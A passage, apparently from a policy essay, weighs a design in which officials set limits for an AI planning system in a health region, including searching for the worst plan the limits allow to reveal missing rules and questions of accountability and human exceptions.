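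The specification can become as hard to follow as the plans it replaces. An official who approves 6,000 limits may not notice that none protects pain relief, and separating aims from methods does not remove the value judgements in the methods. To help her find missing rules, the system could search for the most objectionable plan that her limits allow. If it finds one that closes every hospice, she can learn from a single page that a rule is missing. Nobody appears to have tested this with real officials, and it would work only for harms that the system checks for.

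This approach gives people the most control over values, since one change to the limits affects every later decision. It relies on the verifier to catch most errors, but only people who know the region are likely to spot errors in the world model or the limits. Responsibility is clearer in one respect, because the council can see who approved the limits and when, but that person may have left by the time the limits cause harm. A patient with an unusual case would also have nobody to ask for an exception unless the authority kept a right to a human decision.
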